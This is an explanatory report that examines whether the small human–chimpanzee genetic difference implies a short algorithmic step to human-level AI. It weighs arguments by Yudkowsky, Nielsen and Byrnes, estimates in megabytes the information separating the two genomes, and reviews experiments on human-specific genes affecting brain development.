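# Does the small genetic difference between humans and chimpanzees imply a small algorithmic step to human-level AI?

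## What is the argument from the human–chimpanzee genetic difference?

Humans and chimpanzees descend from a common ancestor that lived some five to seven million years ago, and their DNA is still very similar. Yet only humans have written books, run laboratories or built computers. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) make what this report calls the genetic-difference argument. They reason that because so little DNA separates the two species, the change in design between an ape's mind and a human's must be modest, so an AI system about as capable as an ape might need only a modest improvement to match a person.

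An organism's genome is its full set of DNA, a molecule that works as a very long text written in four chemical letters. The letters are paired across the molecule's two strands, so biologists measure its length in base pairs, and the human genome has roughly 3 billion of them. A bit is the information needed to choose between two options. Choosing one of four letters takes two bits, so the whole genome holds about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. Michael Nielsen, in *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?*, an appendix to the online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, estimates that humans and chimpanzees differ in about 125 million base pairs, some 4 percent of the total.

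A genome of that size cannot store everything an adult knows. The human brain has on the order of 100 trillion connections between nerve cells, and Nielsen estimates that even a coarse description of them would take 70 quadrillion bits, over ten million times what the genome holds. Genes can only fix how a brain grows and how experience changes it. The genetic-difference argument is therefore about learning algorithms rather than learned content. A *learning algorithm* is the architecture and rules by which a brain or an AI system turns experience into ability. *Learned content* is whatever the brain or system has acquired from experience or from others. A child's capacity to pick up the family's language is part of the learning algorithm, while the Korean or French the child ends up speaking is learned content. In a chatbot, the learning algorithm consists of the network's layout and training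 procedure, and the learned content is stored in the billions of numbers that training has adjusted.

Most people interested in the argument worry about, or hope for, an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI ability that, on most accounts, comes from AI systems improving AI. The statistician I. J. Good proposed the idea in 1965. He reasoned that a machine that surpassed every human at intellectual work would also surpass them at designing machines, and so could build a better successor. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky asked how much a mind gains when it uses its abilities to improve itself, and treated human evolution as some of the best evidence available. If the last stretch from ape to human is short, a machine might cross it before most people notice any cause for concern.

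### The premises and the conclusions

In steps, the argument runs like this:

1. The genetic difference between humans and chimpanzees is small.
2. That difference produced the gap in ability between the two species.
3. So the change in the brain's learning algorithm was small.
4. So an *ape-level AI*, meaning a supposed AI system whose general competence matches a chimpanzee's, would need only a small change to reach human level.

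The numbered steps are a reconstruction of the argument. Yudkowsky, Nielsen and the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes each rely on some of them and treat others only briefly. Natural selection could alter the inborn learning algorithm only by altering DNA, so the number of altered letters limits how much new design could have been added. That limit applies only to someone who already has the rest of the ape genome and a living cell to read it, and an AI developer has neither in usable form.

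Even if all four steps hold, the change could be "small" in four different senses, which writers often conflate. It could have a small description length, meaning that few bits are needed to state it in a given language. It could be easy to find, taking few trials or little computation. It could arrive quickly, in calendar time, once researchers get near. Or it could be reachable from today's AI, so that adding it to a current system would produce human-level AI.

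A solution can be short but hard to find and useful for only one problem. For example, finding a safe's six-digit combination by trial can take a million attempts, and the combination won't open other safes. The number of days the search takes depends on how fast the burglar works and how many people help. A reader replying to Byrnes's essay *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) noted that a 30-page guide could largely convey the core of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, but researchers still needed many years to develop it.

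### Three versions

Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues more from evolutionary time and shared anatomy than from counting differences in DNA letters. The early version of his argument appears in a 2008 blog exchange with the economist Robin Hanson, which takes up most of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). There he guessed that a cascade of changes, rather than a single one, had made the difference. In this account, apes that got better at modelling one another got better at modelling themselves, which helped with language, which led to politics, which rewarded wit. He called the guess unoriginal and doubted that anyone could speak on the matter with authority.

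Yudkowsky made a tighter version of the argument in 2011, when he debated Hanson in person at the trading firm Jane Street. He considered at least 90 percent of the genome's 750 megabytes to be junk. He said that chimpanzee and human brains have almost exactly the same areas, though some are larger in humans, and that five million years is too short for evolution to have built major new machinery. He compared human intelligence to the last layer of icing on a cake that chimpanzees already have.

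Yudkowsky supports the point about time with arithmetic from population genetics. A mutation that raises its carriers' fitness by a fraction s has a chance of about 2s of spreading through the whole species. If it does spread, it takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations, where N is the population size. For a 3 percent advantage in a population of 500,000, that means a 6 percent chance and about 875 generations. The parts of complex machinery have to evolve in order, because a gene that helps only alongside another gene gives no advantage until the other is common. Five million years is roughly a quarter of a million generations, which is enough for fewer than 300 changes of that strength one after another. Many more can spread at the same time, so the calculation limits how many adaptations could have built on earlier ones much more tightly than it limits the total amount of change.

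Human brains are also around four times the size of chimpanzee brains, which looks like a simpler explanation, but Yudkowsky argues that most of the difference is "almost certainly algorithmic". Organs can grow quickly under selection, so he thinks *Homo sapiens* would have evolved in much less time if size alone had been enough. On his account, better algorithms made extra brain tissue more worth the energy it uses, and brains grew as a result. This argument is in tension with the point about anatomy. If a human brain closely resembles an enlarged chimpanzee brain, there is less visible evidence of a new algorithm, and size alone becomes a more plausible explanation.

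In 2011 Yudkowsky guessed that AI still required about ten insights on the scale of Judea Pearl's work on causality. Asked separately how many advances in architecture would let one machine outcompete everybody else, he answered that one or two might be enough. Hanson granted that a change in architecture may have made culture possible, but asked how many more such changes remain to be found. He thought humans pulled ahead mainly by accumulating content. He therefore disputed the claim about what produced the gap between humans and chimpanzees, not the small genetic difference.

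Nielsen gives the same facts almost the opposite interpretation. Yudkowsky sees the genetic difference as a small addition to the part that took most of the work, so whoever can build that part should soon manage the rest. Nielsen guesses that the most interesting principles of human thought lie in the difference, though he considers the possibility that the key to intelligence lies in what the two species share. For the sake of argument, he assigns half of the difference to the brain and arrives at an amount of information that no single person could master but a group of specialists perhaps could. He concludes that people could collectively understand the principles. He does not believe that anyone will find a program for intelligence as short as a thousand lines of code, and he quotes with approval the mathematician Jack Schwartz, who suggested that some of the necessary developments might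 be a hundred Nobel prizes away. Nielsen's argument does not imply that the principles would be easy to find or that human-level AI will arrive soon.

Some evidence for a simple learning rule comes from ferrets rather than chimpanzees, in a well-known experiment that Nielsen reports. In 2000 Mriganka Sur's team described rerouting signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets into the part of the brain that normally handles hearing. That tissue developed a map of visual orientation, messier than the usual one, and the ferrets learned to respond to flashes of light. As Nielsen warns, the behavioural tests were crude, so the experiment gives only limited support to the idea that one rule serves many parts of the brain. It also doesn't fit the genetic-difference argument well, because if ferrets have the general rule, then the rule is old and something else must separate humans from chimpanzees.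 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, drew the opposite conclusion from anatomy, arguing that the brain has hundreds of distinct regions and that its power comes from their variety. Nielsen replies that varied regions could still grow out of common principles, which is true but does not show that they do.

Byrnes, of the Astera Institute, makes the strongest claim of the three, although he gives chimpanzees only one sentence. He regards the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, as roughly one uniform learning algorithm that starts from random settings. For anyone who doubts this, he offers an argument about the whole brain. Its algorithm has to fit in a small genome, little evolution separates humans from chimpanzees, and humans went on to invent farming, science and rockets without further changes to the brain. Byrnes infers that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence"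 that nobody has yet found and that language models lack.

Once a system with that core is visibly relevant to human-level AI, Byrnes expects it to take 0 to 30 person-years of research, over zero to two calendar years, to reach superintelligence, meaning AI that works things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. By his reading, the forecast *AI 2027* assumes millions of person-years for the same step. Byrnes argues that most of the work comes before the system is visibly relevant, because a new kind of system won't get much attention until it does something language models cannot. In 2025 he estimated that such a system was probably 5 to 25 years away.

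Byrnes also expects the computing needs to be tiny, with roughly one consumer gaming graphics card enough both to train the AI from scratch and to run it. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) gives his reasoning about running it. He gives a 75 percent chance that a single high-end gaming PC of that year could run, at human speed, an AI with the abilities of the mathematician John von Neumann. He starts from the 10^13 to 10^14 signals that cross the brain's synapses each second, allows one arithmetic operation per signal, and treats 10^14 operations per second as more than enough. On memory, he argues that the brain's 100 trillion connections hold no more than about 100 billion bits of learned information. The median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was some three thousand times higher for processing speed, even though Byrnes considers the standard of ability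 in that forecast much lower. His figures rest on how brains compute and are independent of the argument from the genetic difference.

Byrnes also denies that the missing piece can be reached from today's language models, which he considers the wrong class of algorithm. He has softened slightly on what those models can do. In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*, from early 2026, he withdrew the word "plateau" and admitted that the models are more powerful than he would have guessed beforehand. He still expected a different kind of system to overtake them. In replies to *Foom and Doom 1* on the forum LessWrong, one reader doubted that the brain's algorithm is simple enough for people to discover more or less all at once. Another thought that machine learning may already have much of it. This reader noted that several rival network designs perform about as well as the standard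 one, and took this to suggest that most gains come from scale.

Whether the genetic difference is small depends on what one counts, with estimates from a few megabytes to tens of megabytes. Whether it produced the gap in ability depends partly on what the human-specific changes (DNA changes that arose on the human line after the split) do in a growing brain. Other possible explanations are brain size, a long childhood, and cumulative culture, the knowledge and skills that people pass on and improve over generations beyond what one individual could invent. Even if the small difference in DNA reflects a small change in the learning algorithm, this helps an AI developer only if a short edit to an ape genome is also a short edit to an AI system. The argument depends most on the step from brains to machines. That step requires that a short design be findable, that engineers get from ape level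 to human level about as easily as evolution did, and that "ape-level AI" describe a stage that real systems pass through. The history of small changes in machine learning, some with large effects, provides a test of this step that doesn't depend on apes.

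## How much information separates the two genomes?

At two bits each, Nielsen's 125 million differing base pairs come to 250 million bits, or about 31 megabytes. If half of that is for the brain, the brain's share is about 16 megabytes. In Neural Networks and Deep Learning, Nielsen compares this share to 25 million words of English, some 30 times the length of the King James Bible.

The number of differing letters is the only measured figure in this calculation. Nobody knows what share of the difference affects the brain, as Nielsen admits, and one half may well be too high. Some of the fastest-changing DNA in apes belongs to the immune system. *Human and Chimpanzee* (2025), an article on the evolution blog The Panda's Thumb, also cites a 2005 comparison in which gene activity differed particularly little between human and chimpanzee brains.

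The figure of two bits per letter is also a guess, and could be too high or too low. DNA is repetitive, so many letters would take fewer than two bits to record. But the total leaves out the location of each difference in the genome, and for scattered changes the location takes far more bits to record than the letter.

The genetic-difference argument depends on a *conditional description length*, the number of bits needed to specify one thing when another, such as an ape genome, is already given. The starting genome should be that of the common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees, because about half of the differences between the two species' genomes arose on the chimpanzee side of the split and played no part in making humans.

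### Why the percentages disagree

The Chimpanzee Sequencing and Analysis Consortium published a draft chimpanzee genome in 2005. The consortium found about 35 million single-letter differences between the chimpanzee and human genomes, or 1.23 percent of the letters it could line up. It also found about 5 million insertions and deletions, which are stretches of DNA that one genome has and the other lacks. *What makes us human* gives their combined length as roughly 90 million letters. Adding the single-letter differences brings the total to 125 million, the same total Nielsen uses.

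The draft covered 94 percent of the more loosely packed DNA that holds most genes, according to *The Jewels of Our Genome*. Some of the 35 million differences vary within a species, so they don't separate humans from chimpanzees. Leaving those out lowers the single-letter difference to 1.06 percent.

In April 2025, *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* (Yoo, Rhie and colleagues, 2025) described nearly complete genomes for six ape species, including the chimpanzee. These genomes cover the highly repetitive regions that earlier projects had skipped. Between 12.5 and 27.3 percent of an ape genome failed to line up one-to-one with another ape's. For humans and chimpanzees the figure is about 13 percent, or about 15 percent with single-letter differences included. *Human and chimp genome comparison* (2025), a post on biologist Jerry Coyne's blog Why Evolution Is True, at first called the familiar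 98 percent similarity wrong. An update explained that 98 and 85 percent come from two different ways of calculating similarity.

The Panda's Thumb illustrates the two methods with a stretch of 60 letters. One letter differs, and the human version has nine extra letters in a row. Two mutations produced these differences, so counting mutations gives a difference of 2 in 60, or 3.3 percent. Counting every affected letter gives 10 in 60, or 16.7 percent. Both figures are correct, but a long insertion usually takes only one mutation, so the lower figure is a better guide to how much evolutionary change took place.

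By the letter-counting method, differences within a species are also large. Two sets of chimpanzee chromosomes differ by 8.8 percent. The chromosomes that one gorilla inherited from its mother differ from those it inherited from its father by 13.8 percent, slightly more than humans differ from chimpanzees. Some of that difference may reflect imperfect assembly of the gorilla genome. Even so, we can learn very little about how brains differ between species from a measure that is this high within one animal.

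Repeated sequence accounts for much of the extra difference, but its exact share is hard to give because alignment software is unreliable on repeats. Yoo and colleagues found that gaps affect 5 to 15 times as many letters as single-letter changes do, and they attribute this partly to real rearrangement and partly to the limits of alignment. On average, about 327 million letters in each ape lineage, a tenth of the genome, lie in regions that differ in structure. Many of these are the repetitive middles and ends of chromosomes, but others are duplicated stretches that contain genes, so not all of the 327 million letters are padding.

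Repeats take up a lot of DNA but need few bits to describe. The gorilla genome contains about 3.8 million letters of one repeat whose unit is around 36 letters long, while the chimpanzee genome contains about 56,000. At two bits per letter, the extra gorilla sequence would take about 7.5 million bits. If the copies were identical, writing the unit once and stating the number of copies would take fewer than 100 bits. Real copies vary somewhat, so the actual number of bits is between those figures.

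A reader of the Why Evolution Is True post suggested compressing the two genomes separately and then together with gzip, a common compression program. The space saved by compressing them together would show how much of one genome a computer can reconstruct from the other. Gzip only finds matches within about the previous 32 kilobytes, so the test would need a program that can find them anywhere in the genome. The test would also count changes that have no effect on the animal as fully as those that do.

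### The cost of writing down the changes

Suppose that *k* letters out of *N* have changed. Specifying which ones takes the base-2 logarithm of the number of ways to choose *k* items from *N*. When *k* is much smaller than *N*, that is close to

*k* × (log₂(*N*/*k*) + 1.44) bits.

Each changed letter could have become any of three others, so naming the new letter adds log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits per change.

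*Evolution explains the differences between the human and chimpanzee genomes* (2025), a post on biochemist Laurence Moran's blog Sandwalk, gives 3.1 billion letters as the best current estimate of *N*. Assuming both lineages changed equally fast, *k* is half of the consortium's 35 million differences, or 17.5 million. Each change then takes about 10.5 bits to specify, nearly 9 of them for its location. The total is about 23 megabytes, which is more than Nielsen's 16 megabytes for the brain even though it leaves out insertions, deletions and all changes in the chimpanzee lineage.

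Other reasonable inputs don't change the total much. Excluding variation within species lowers it to about 20 megabytes, while Moran's higher count of 22 million changes per lineage raises it to 28. The formula treats every location and every new letter as equally likely. Real mutations cluster, and some swaps are more common than others, so a code that used these patterns would need somewhat fewer bits.

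Insertions and deletions add more. If half of the 5 million happened on the human line, recording their locations takes about 4 megabytes. Spelling out half of the 90 million letters involved would add at most 11 megabytes, and less in practice, because deleted letters don't need to be spelled out and many inserted ones are copies of DNA found elsewhere in the genome. That brings the total for the human line to just under 40 megabytes. Spelling out all 327 million letters of structurally divergent DNA could push the total past 100 megabytes, but the repeats can be described much more briefly.

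Most of these bits describe mutations that spread by luck. Moran starts from the roughly 100 new mutations that each child carries, most of which neither help nor harm. A neutral mutation has only a tiny chance of spreading through the whole population. A larger population makes that chance smaller but produces more mutations, and the two effects cancel, so about 100 neutral mutations per generation eventually become universal whatever the population's size. At that rate, 22 million changes take 220,000 generations, or about 6 million years at 27.5 years each. Yoo and colleagues date the split to between 5.5 and 6.3 million years ago. The number of differences is therefore about what one would expect if selection had favoured no new mutations since the split.

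Only a small fraction of the tens of millions of mutations likely contributed significantly to human traits, according to Luo, Mangan and colleagues (2026) in *Intraspecific sequence variation and complete genomes refine the identification of rapidly evolved*. Nobody has measured that fraction. A reader of Coyne's post put protein-coding DNA at 1.5 percent of the human genome and regulatory DNA, which controls when and where genes are active, at about 5 percent. The geneticist Katie Pollard said in Live Science's *Do humans and chimps really share nearly 99% of their DNA?* that most of the differences lie outside protein-coding DNA.

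If 5 percent of the 17.5 million changes affect function, those 875,000 changes take about 1.6 megabytes to record. The 5 percent is an assumption, loosely based on the amount of regulatory DNA. At 10 percent the size is 3 megabytes, and at 1 percent it is about 375 kilobytes. The size falls a little more slowly than the number of changes because recording each change's position takes more bits when the changes are more spread out.

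A stricter count would include only changes that spread because they helped their carriers. If there were 10,000 of them, which is only a round number, they would take about 27 kilobytes at 21 bits each. That is roughly the information in a short novel at Nielsen's rate of one bit per letter of English.

Luo and colleagues provide a rough check on this estimate. They looked for the stretches of DNA that changed most between the human–chimpanzee ancestor and the ancestor of the modern people in their sample, requiring at least 29 changes within 500 letters. They found 1,596 such regions, covering 1.7 million letters, or 0.05 percent of the genome. That implies at least 46,000 changes, which would take about 110 kilobytes to write down if each is a single-letter change. The regions show signs of past selection, but they also mutate unusually fast, so many of the changes are probably accidental.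 Useful changes also occurred elsewhere. The regions therefore support a figure in the tens or hundreds of kilobytes but don't set a firm limit in either direction.

An earlier search for such regions found 3,268, but it used a single human genome to represent the species, so it counted some variation among people as change since the split. The new search compared eight sets of human chromosomes, though none from African populations, and variation missing from that sample could still inflate the count. The same method found 2,517 fast-changing regions on the chimpanzee line and 2,403 on the bonobo line. Humans don't stand out for the amount of rapid change in their DNA, so explaining human abilities requires looking at what particular changes did.

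Smith (2006), in *Information content of human intelligence and life*, reached a similarly small figure without comparing genomes. He estimated the information needed to describe the network of proteins and other chemicals that runs a human cell, and got either 2.4 or 32 million bits, depending on whether the different ways of cutting and joining a gene's message matter. He then assigned 2 percent of this to whatever makes humans intelligent, which gives 6 or 81 kilobytes. The 2 percent is his own estimate, and the result is proportional to it, so his calculation adds little independent support.

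### How much could selection have stored?

Another way to put an upper limit on the useful part of the difference is to ask how much information natural selection could have added since the split. If two parents have 16 children and on average only two live to breed, selection has reduced the candidates by a factor of eight, which is three halvings, or three bits. In *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, Yudkowsky uses this example and puts mammals at around one bit per generation, shared among all the genes under selection in the whole population. *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)* traces the underlying idea to the geneticist Motoo Kimura or even to Ronald Fisher.

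If the split happened 6.5 million years ago and a generation lasts 25 years, there have been 260,000 generations. At one bit per generation, selection could have stored 260,000 bits, or about 32 kilobytes. Moran's 220,000 generations would give about 27 kilobytes. Both results are close to the information needed to specify 10,000 selected changes, but this is a coincidence, since nobody measured the 10,000 figure.

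If this ceiling held, it would strongly support the claim that the useful difference is tiny, but it depends on assumptions that fail for sexually reproducing animals. Yudkowsky had used the same reasoning to argue that a mammal can have at most 25 megabytes of meaningful DNA, because selection has to keep removing copying errors from every meaningful letter. He then wrote a simulation to check the argument, but it didn't give the expected result. Wei Dai, another contributor to the discussion, rewrote the program and found that the amount of meaningful DNA selection could maintain scaled with the inverse square of the mutation rate. If that holds generally, the entire human genome could be meaningful. Yudkowsky added a warning to the essay advising readers not to cite his calculation, though he still thought that about one bit per generation fits the observed pace of evolution.

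Recombination, the shuffling of the parents' DNA in sexual reproduction, can raise the ceiling. If a genome has 10,000 sites, each with a better and a worse letter, and children receive a random mixture, a typical child gets 5,000 of the better letters, give or take 50. If only the best half of the children survive, the survivors will average about 5,040. Removing half of the children counts as one bit in Yudkowsky's accounting, but it gives the average survivor about 40 more of the better letters. Shuffling then creates new combinations, so selection can do much the same in the next generation. Without shuffling, children inherit a parent's genome whole. The best genome soon takes over, and further progress has to wait for new mutations.

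*On Non-Random Mating, Adaptive Evolution, and Information Theory* credits the physicist David MacKay with showing in 1999 that recombination lets a species acquire information faster. In his model, a population that relies on mutation alone gains up to about one bit per generation, while one with recombination can gain a number of bits on the order of the square root of the genome's size. For a genome with 100 million relevant sites, that is around 10,000 bits per generation, and 260,000 generations would be far more than enough to set every site. The model assumes that a great many sites have useful variation at once and that their effects add up. In a real species, helpful mutations may be too rare for selection to work nearly that fast.

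*Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* (Hledík, Barton and Tkačik, 2022) proves a more general limit. It defines information as how far selection has shifted the likely outcomes of evolution away from what mutation and chance alone would produce. In a sexual species where selection acts on both parents, the gain per generation is at most twice the population size times a measure of how much fitness varies. If half of the population fails to breed and the rest breed equally, the measure is one bit. Yudkowsky took that one bit as the limit for his figure, but the paper's limit for 10,000 breeding individuals is 20,000 bits per generation.

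Population size matters because weak selection stores information more efficiently than strong selection. Suppose one individual in 10,000 carries a helpful mutation. If only that individual's descendants could breed, the mutation would take over at once, but most of that selection would only have made it spread faster. Weak selection slightly raises the odds that the mutation eventually spreads, and the outcome otherwise depends on chance. In this population, weak selection can store up to 10,000 times as much information per unit of fitness variation. Kimura and the biologist Robert Worden derived much stricter limits because their calculations left out chance.

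This kind of selection spreads information thinly across many sites. Hledík and colleagues simulated 40 individuals with 1,000 relevant sites and found that very weak selection maintained about 88 bits in total, less than a tenth of a bit per site. If human evolution worked partly in this way, the selected changes can't be cleanly listed and counted, and 10,000 could be much too low.

Fitness usually varies far less than it does when half of a population fails to breed. If we assume, for illustration, a variance in relative fitness of 0.01 and 10,000 breeding individuals, the limit is about 144 bits per generation, or 4.7 megabytes since the split. The 5 percent assumption requires only 1.6 megabytes, so the theory of selection does not rule it out.

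| What the count includes | Assumption | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Nielsen's total | 125 million letters at two bits each | 31 MB |
| Nielsen's share for the brain | half of the total | 16 MB |
| Single-letter changes on the human line | 17.5 million changes | 23 MB |
| The same, with insertions and deletions | no saving from copied DNA | just under 40 MB |
| Changes that do something | 5 percent of 17.5 million | 1.6 MB |
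| Changes that selection favoured | 10,000 changes | 27 KB |
| Older ceiling on selection | one bit for each of 260,000 generations | 32 KB |

The human-specific genetic changes that matter plausibly take up between a few tens of kilobytes and about 3 megabytes. All the human-specific changes together take up 20 to 40 megabytes, but most of that is chance mutations that had no effect. The changes that matter for the brain must take up less than the changes that matter overall. The hundredfold range comes almost entirely from uncertainty about how many changes had any effect. More complete genomes won't resolve this uncertainty, because the answer depends on what the changes do in a living animal.

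## What do the human-specific changes do to the developing brain?

Most of the human-specific changes that biologists have explained affect how many neurons the brain makes, how quickly they mature or how densely they connect. So far, none looks like a new kind of computing component. These findings partly support the genetic-difference argument, because they show that short edits to DNA can have large effects on brain tissue. But they fit equally well with the rival view that humans use roughly an ape's learning algorithm in a bigger brain that takes longer to grow. The evidence is also skewed toward growth, which is much easier to measure in a laboratory than learning.

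### Old genes, new settings

Regulatory DNA includes enhancers, short stretches that raise the activity of a gene, sometimes a distant one. A change to a protein affects every tissue that uses it, while a change to an enhancer may affect one tissue for a few weeks of development. Song, Greenberg and colleagues, in *Genomic approaches for understanding the evolution of the human brain* (2026), cite studies of several vertebrates suggesting that more than 80 percent of adaptive changes lie outside protein-coding DNA.

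Many experiments focus on *human accelerated regions* (HARs), stretches of DNA that stayed nearly the same in other mammals for tens of millions of years and then changed quickly in the human lineage. The long stability suggests that a region does something useful, and the rapid change suggests that its function shifted. The early searches found 3,171 HARs, and later ones found 312 and 1,674. The counts differ because each team set its own standard for stability and speed of change. Some HARs lie near DNA associated with the skeletal proportions of upright walking, so not all of them concern the brain.

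HARs average about 260 letters, according to *An ancient enhancer rapidly evolving in the human lineage promotes neural development* (Tan, Higgins and colleagues, 2025), so all 3,171 would cover some 820,000 letters, less than 0.03 percent of the genome. Even if every one of those letters had changed, HARs would account for little more than 2 percent of the single-letter differences between humans and chimpanzees. UCSF's *Human Chromosomes Evolved at Hyperspeed to Give Us Better Brains* (2025) is therefore wrong to describe them as a big portion of the 1 percent difference between the two species.

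HARs seem to have changed the activity of genes they already regulated, with little sign that they brought new genes into use. The best evidence comes from *Resolving the three-dimensional interactome of human accelerated regions*, in which Pal, Noble and colleagues (2025) identified the genes that HARs contact in human and chimpanzee neural stem cells. For 1,590 HARs, they found 2,963 target genes that were the same in both species. Many of these shared targets guide brain development, and they were more likely than other genes to differ in activity between the species. The genes that a HAR contacted in only one species had no common function and were not more likely to differ in activity.

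In one of the clearest experiments on a single HAR, Mosti, Liu and colleagues (2026) put the human version of HAR1984 into chimpanzee cells and the chimpanzee version into human cells (*Species-specific chromatin architecture and neurogenesis mediated by a human enhancer*). They grew the cells into organoids, clumps of brain-like tissue a few millimetres across. The swap gave chimpanzee organoids more neurons and progenitors, the dividing cells that produce neurons, and gave human organoids fewer. Since the effect reversed with the direction of the swap, damage from the editing is an unlikely explanation. Mice with the human version grew a thicker cortex with folds in places, although a mouse's cortex is normally smooth.

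HAR123, which Tan's team studied, is more directly connected to learning. Nine of its 442 letters differ between humans and chimpanzees. At the 21 bits per change used earlier for rare selected changes, those differences take about 24 bytes to write down. Human stem cells without HAR123 had trouble forming neural progenitors. The chimpanzee and mouse versions restored much of that ability, and the human version differed from them only subtly.

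Tan and colleagues also deleted HAR123 from mice and compared 16 of them with 16 normal littermates. The altered mice learned mazes normally, but in two tests they failed to adjust when the visual cue for finding the target moved. So mice need HAR123 to relearn, but the experiment doesn't show whether the nine human changes improved relearning, because none of the mice in these tests carried the human version.

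Other HARs affect the wiring of neurons. Cui, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative characterization of human accelerated regions in neurons*, tested 20 HARs in neurons grown from human and chimpanzee stem cells. They linked one DNA variant to higher activity of the gene SOCS2 and more growth of neurites, the thin projections that carry signals between neurons. UCSF, where the work took place, reports that human neurons grew several neurites and chimpanzee neurons grew only one, but that chimpanzee neurons given human HARs grew more than one.

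These results come from promising candidates, and broader searches turn up far fewer effects. One screen that Song and colleagues review deleted 409 HARs from neural stem cells, one at a time, and only 15 deletions changed how fast the cells multiplied. *Mapping cis- and trans-regulatory target genes of human-specific deletions* (2025) describes a screen of 6,358 stretches of DNA that chimpanzees have and humans lack. The screen found 20 that control gene activity in chimpanzee stem cells. Many of the others may do nothing, but several enhancers often control the same gene, so silencing one that matters can have no visible effect.

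### Extra copies of genes

A copying error occasionally duplicates all or part of a gene. The original can keep its function while the copy changes. Song and colleagues count around 10 of the roughly 100 gene duplications in humans as active, present in every human genome examined, and free of common variants that would cut the protein short.

Several of the human-specific changes affect how many neurons the brain produces. *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution* (2024) explains that radial glia, the stem cells of the developing cortex, usually divide into another stem cell and a more specialised cell, often a basal progenitor. Basal progenitors can divide again before they produce neurons, so having more of them raises the final number of neurons, especially in the upper layers of the cortex, which form last.

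The gene ARHGAP11B arose about 5 million years ago as a partial copy of an older gene. A later mutation of a single letter gave its protein a new ending, and only the mutated form increases basal progenitors. In *Human-specific ARHGAP11B ensures human-like basal progenitor levels in hominid cerebral organoids* (2022), Fischer, Fernández Ortuño and colleagues added the gene to chimpanzee organoids. Two days later, the share of basal progenitors among the treated cells and their offspring had doubled, a rise of about 10 percentage points. When the team blocked the gene's action in human organoids, basal progenitors fell to the chimpanzee level.

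Fischer's team concludes that ARHGAP11B contributed greatly to the growth of the human cortex. The organoid experiments alone can't establish that, because the team added the gene in a form that is always switched on and took most of the data from one human and one chimpanzee cell line. Some of the contrast could therefore reflect two individuals rather than two species. The marmoset experiment that the team summarises avoids the first problem, because the gene was under its own normal control. Those fetuses developed a larger and more folded cortex. In another experiment, mice with natural levels of the protein had a larger cortex as adults and did better on cognitive tests.

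The effect also depends on the animal. In mice, ARHGAP11B mostly adds an intermediate kind of progenitor. In ferrets, Kalebic, Gilardi and colleagues found a marked increase in basal radial glia, the progenitors that biologists consider most important for a large cortex (*Human-specific ARHGAP11B induces hallmarks of neocortical expansion in developing ferret neocortex*, 2018). The gene acts partly by changing how progenitors use fuel, according to *Transcriptional Regulators and Human-Specific/Primate-Specific Genes in Neocortical Neurogenesis* (2020). Knowing its exact sequence would teach us very little about thinking, because nearly everything that turns extra progenitors into a working cortex was already in the ape genome.

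The NOTCH2NL genes, which are partial copies of a gene called NOTCH2, also increase the number of neurons by making stem cells renew themselves more often before turning into neurons. Other apes have similar copies, but these seem unable to make a stable protein. *Genetic diversity and regulatory features of human-specific NOTCH2NL duplications* (Real, Hebbar and colleagues, 2026) confirms that the three working human copies share a deletion of four DNA letters that the ape copies lack. It dates the protein-coding copies to between 2.2 and 3.7 million years ago.

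Biologists disagree about which cells these genes multiply. *Human-Specific Genes, Cortical Progenitor Cells, and Microcephaly* (2021) compares experiments on mouse embryos. In one, the gene copy NOTCH2NLA increased the number of dividing basal progenitors, while in another, NOTCH2NLB kept cells in the earlier stem-cell zone and had no effect on basal progenitors. Real's team later found that gene conversion, in which one copy overwrites another, had replaced NOTCH2NLB with NOTCH2NLA in 23 of 69 human genome sequences. Because the two proteins are nearly identical, the total amount of protein may matter more than which copy produces it.

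Some evidence from living brains comes from people who are missing a stretch of chromosome 1 that includes NOTCH2NL genes, or who have an extra copy of it. *1q21.1 distal copy number variants are associated with cerebral and cognitive alterations* reports that brain measures such as cortical surface area rise with the number of copies. But the stretch contains other genes, so NOTCH2NL is only a candidate cause. *A dyad of human-specific NBPF14 and NOTCH2NLB orchestrates cortical progenitor abundance* (2025) reports that a neighbouring gene, NBPF14, also affects progenitors and works together with NOTCH2NLB.

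SRGAP2C affects synapses, the connections between neurons. It arose about 2.4 million years ago as a shortened copy of SRGAP2A, a gene that limits the number of synapses and speeds up their maturation. The shortened protein binds to the SRGAP2A protein and blocks it. As a result, neurons form more synapses, which take longer to mature (Schmidt, Kupferman and colleagues, 2019, *The human-specific paralogs SRGAP2B and SRGAP2C differentially modulate SRGAP2A-dependent synaptic development*).

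Other human-specific changes seem to weaken an existing restraint. *TSC tunes progenitor balance and upper layer neuron generation* links enhancers that became more active in humans to the level of TSC proteins, and proposes that a lower level let the cortex make more upper-layer neurons. In *3D epigenome of glial cell types in developing human cortex* (2026), silencing one HAR reduced the activity of ROCK2, a gene that holds back cell division, and more progenitors divided, although the result was clear with only one of the two tools the team used. A mutation can weaken a restraint in many ways, so it is less surprising that changing a few DNA letters was enough to affect brain development.

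Slower development is visible in single cells. *Species-specific maturation profiles of human, chimpanzee and bonobo neural cells* (2019) compared neurons grown from stem cells. Human neurons lagged behind at first, but after four to five weeks they had longer branches, denser contact points and higher firing rates than the others. Since all the cells grew under the same conditions, at least part of the delay must come from the neurons themselves. The delay could matter for learning if synapses change most easily while they are forming. Synapse formation takes about 5 to 10 years in humans and months in macaques, according to *Exploring the singularity of human neurons* (2025).

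### Single letters that promised too much

FOXP2 became famous as a "language gene" because damaged copies cause a severe speech and language disorder. The human protein differs from the chimpanzee's by two amino acids. Wolfgang Enard's team put both changes into mice and reported in 2009 that the pups' calls differed. Some neurons deep in the brain also had longer branches, and their synapses changed strength more readily. This effect on synapses is among the few hints that a human-specific change altered learning, though the evidence comes from mice.

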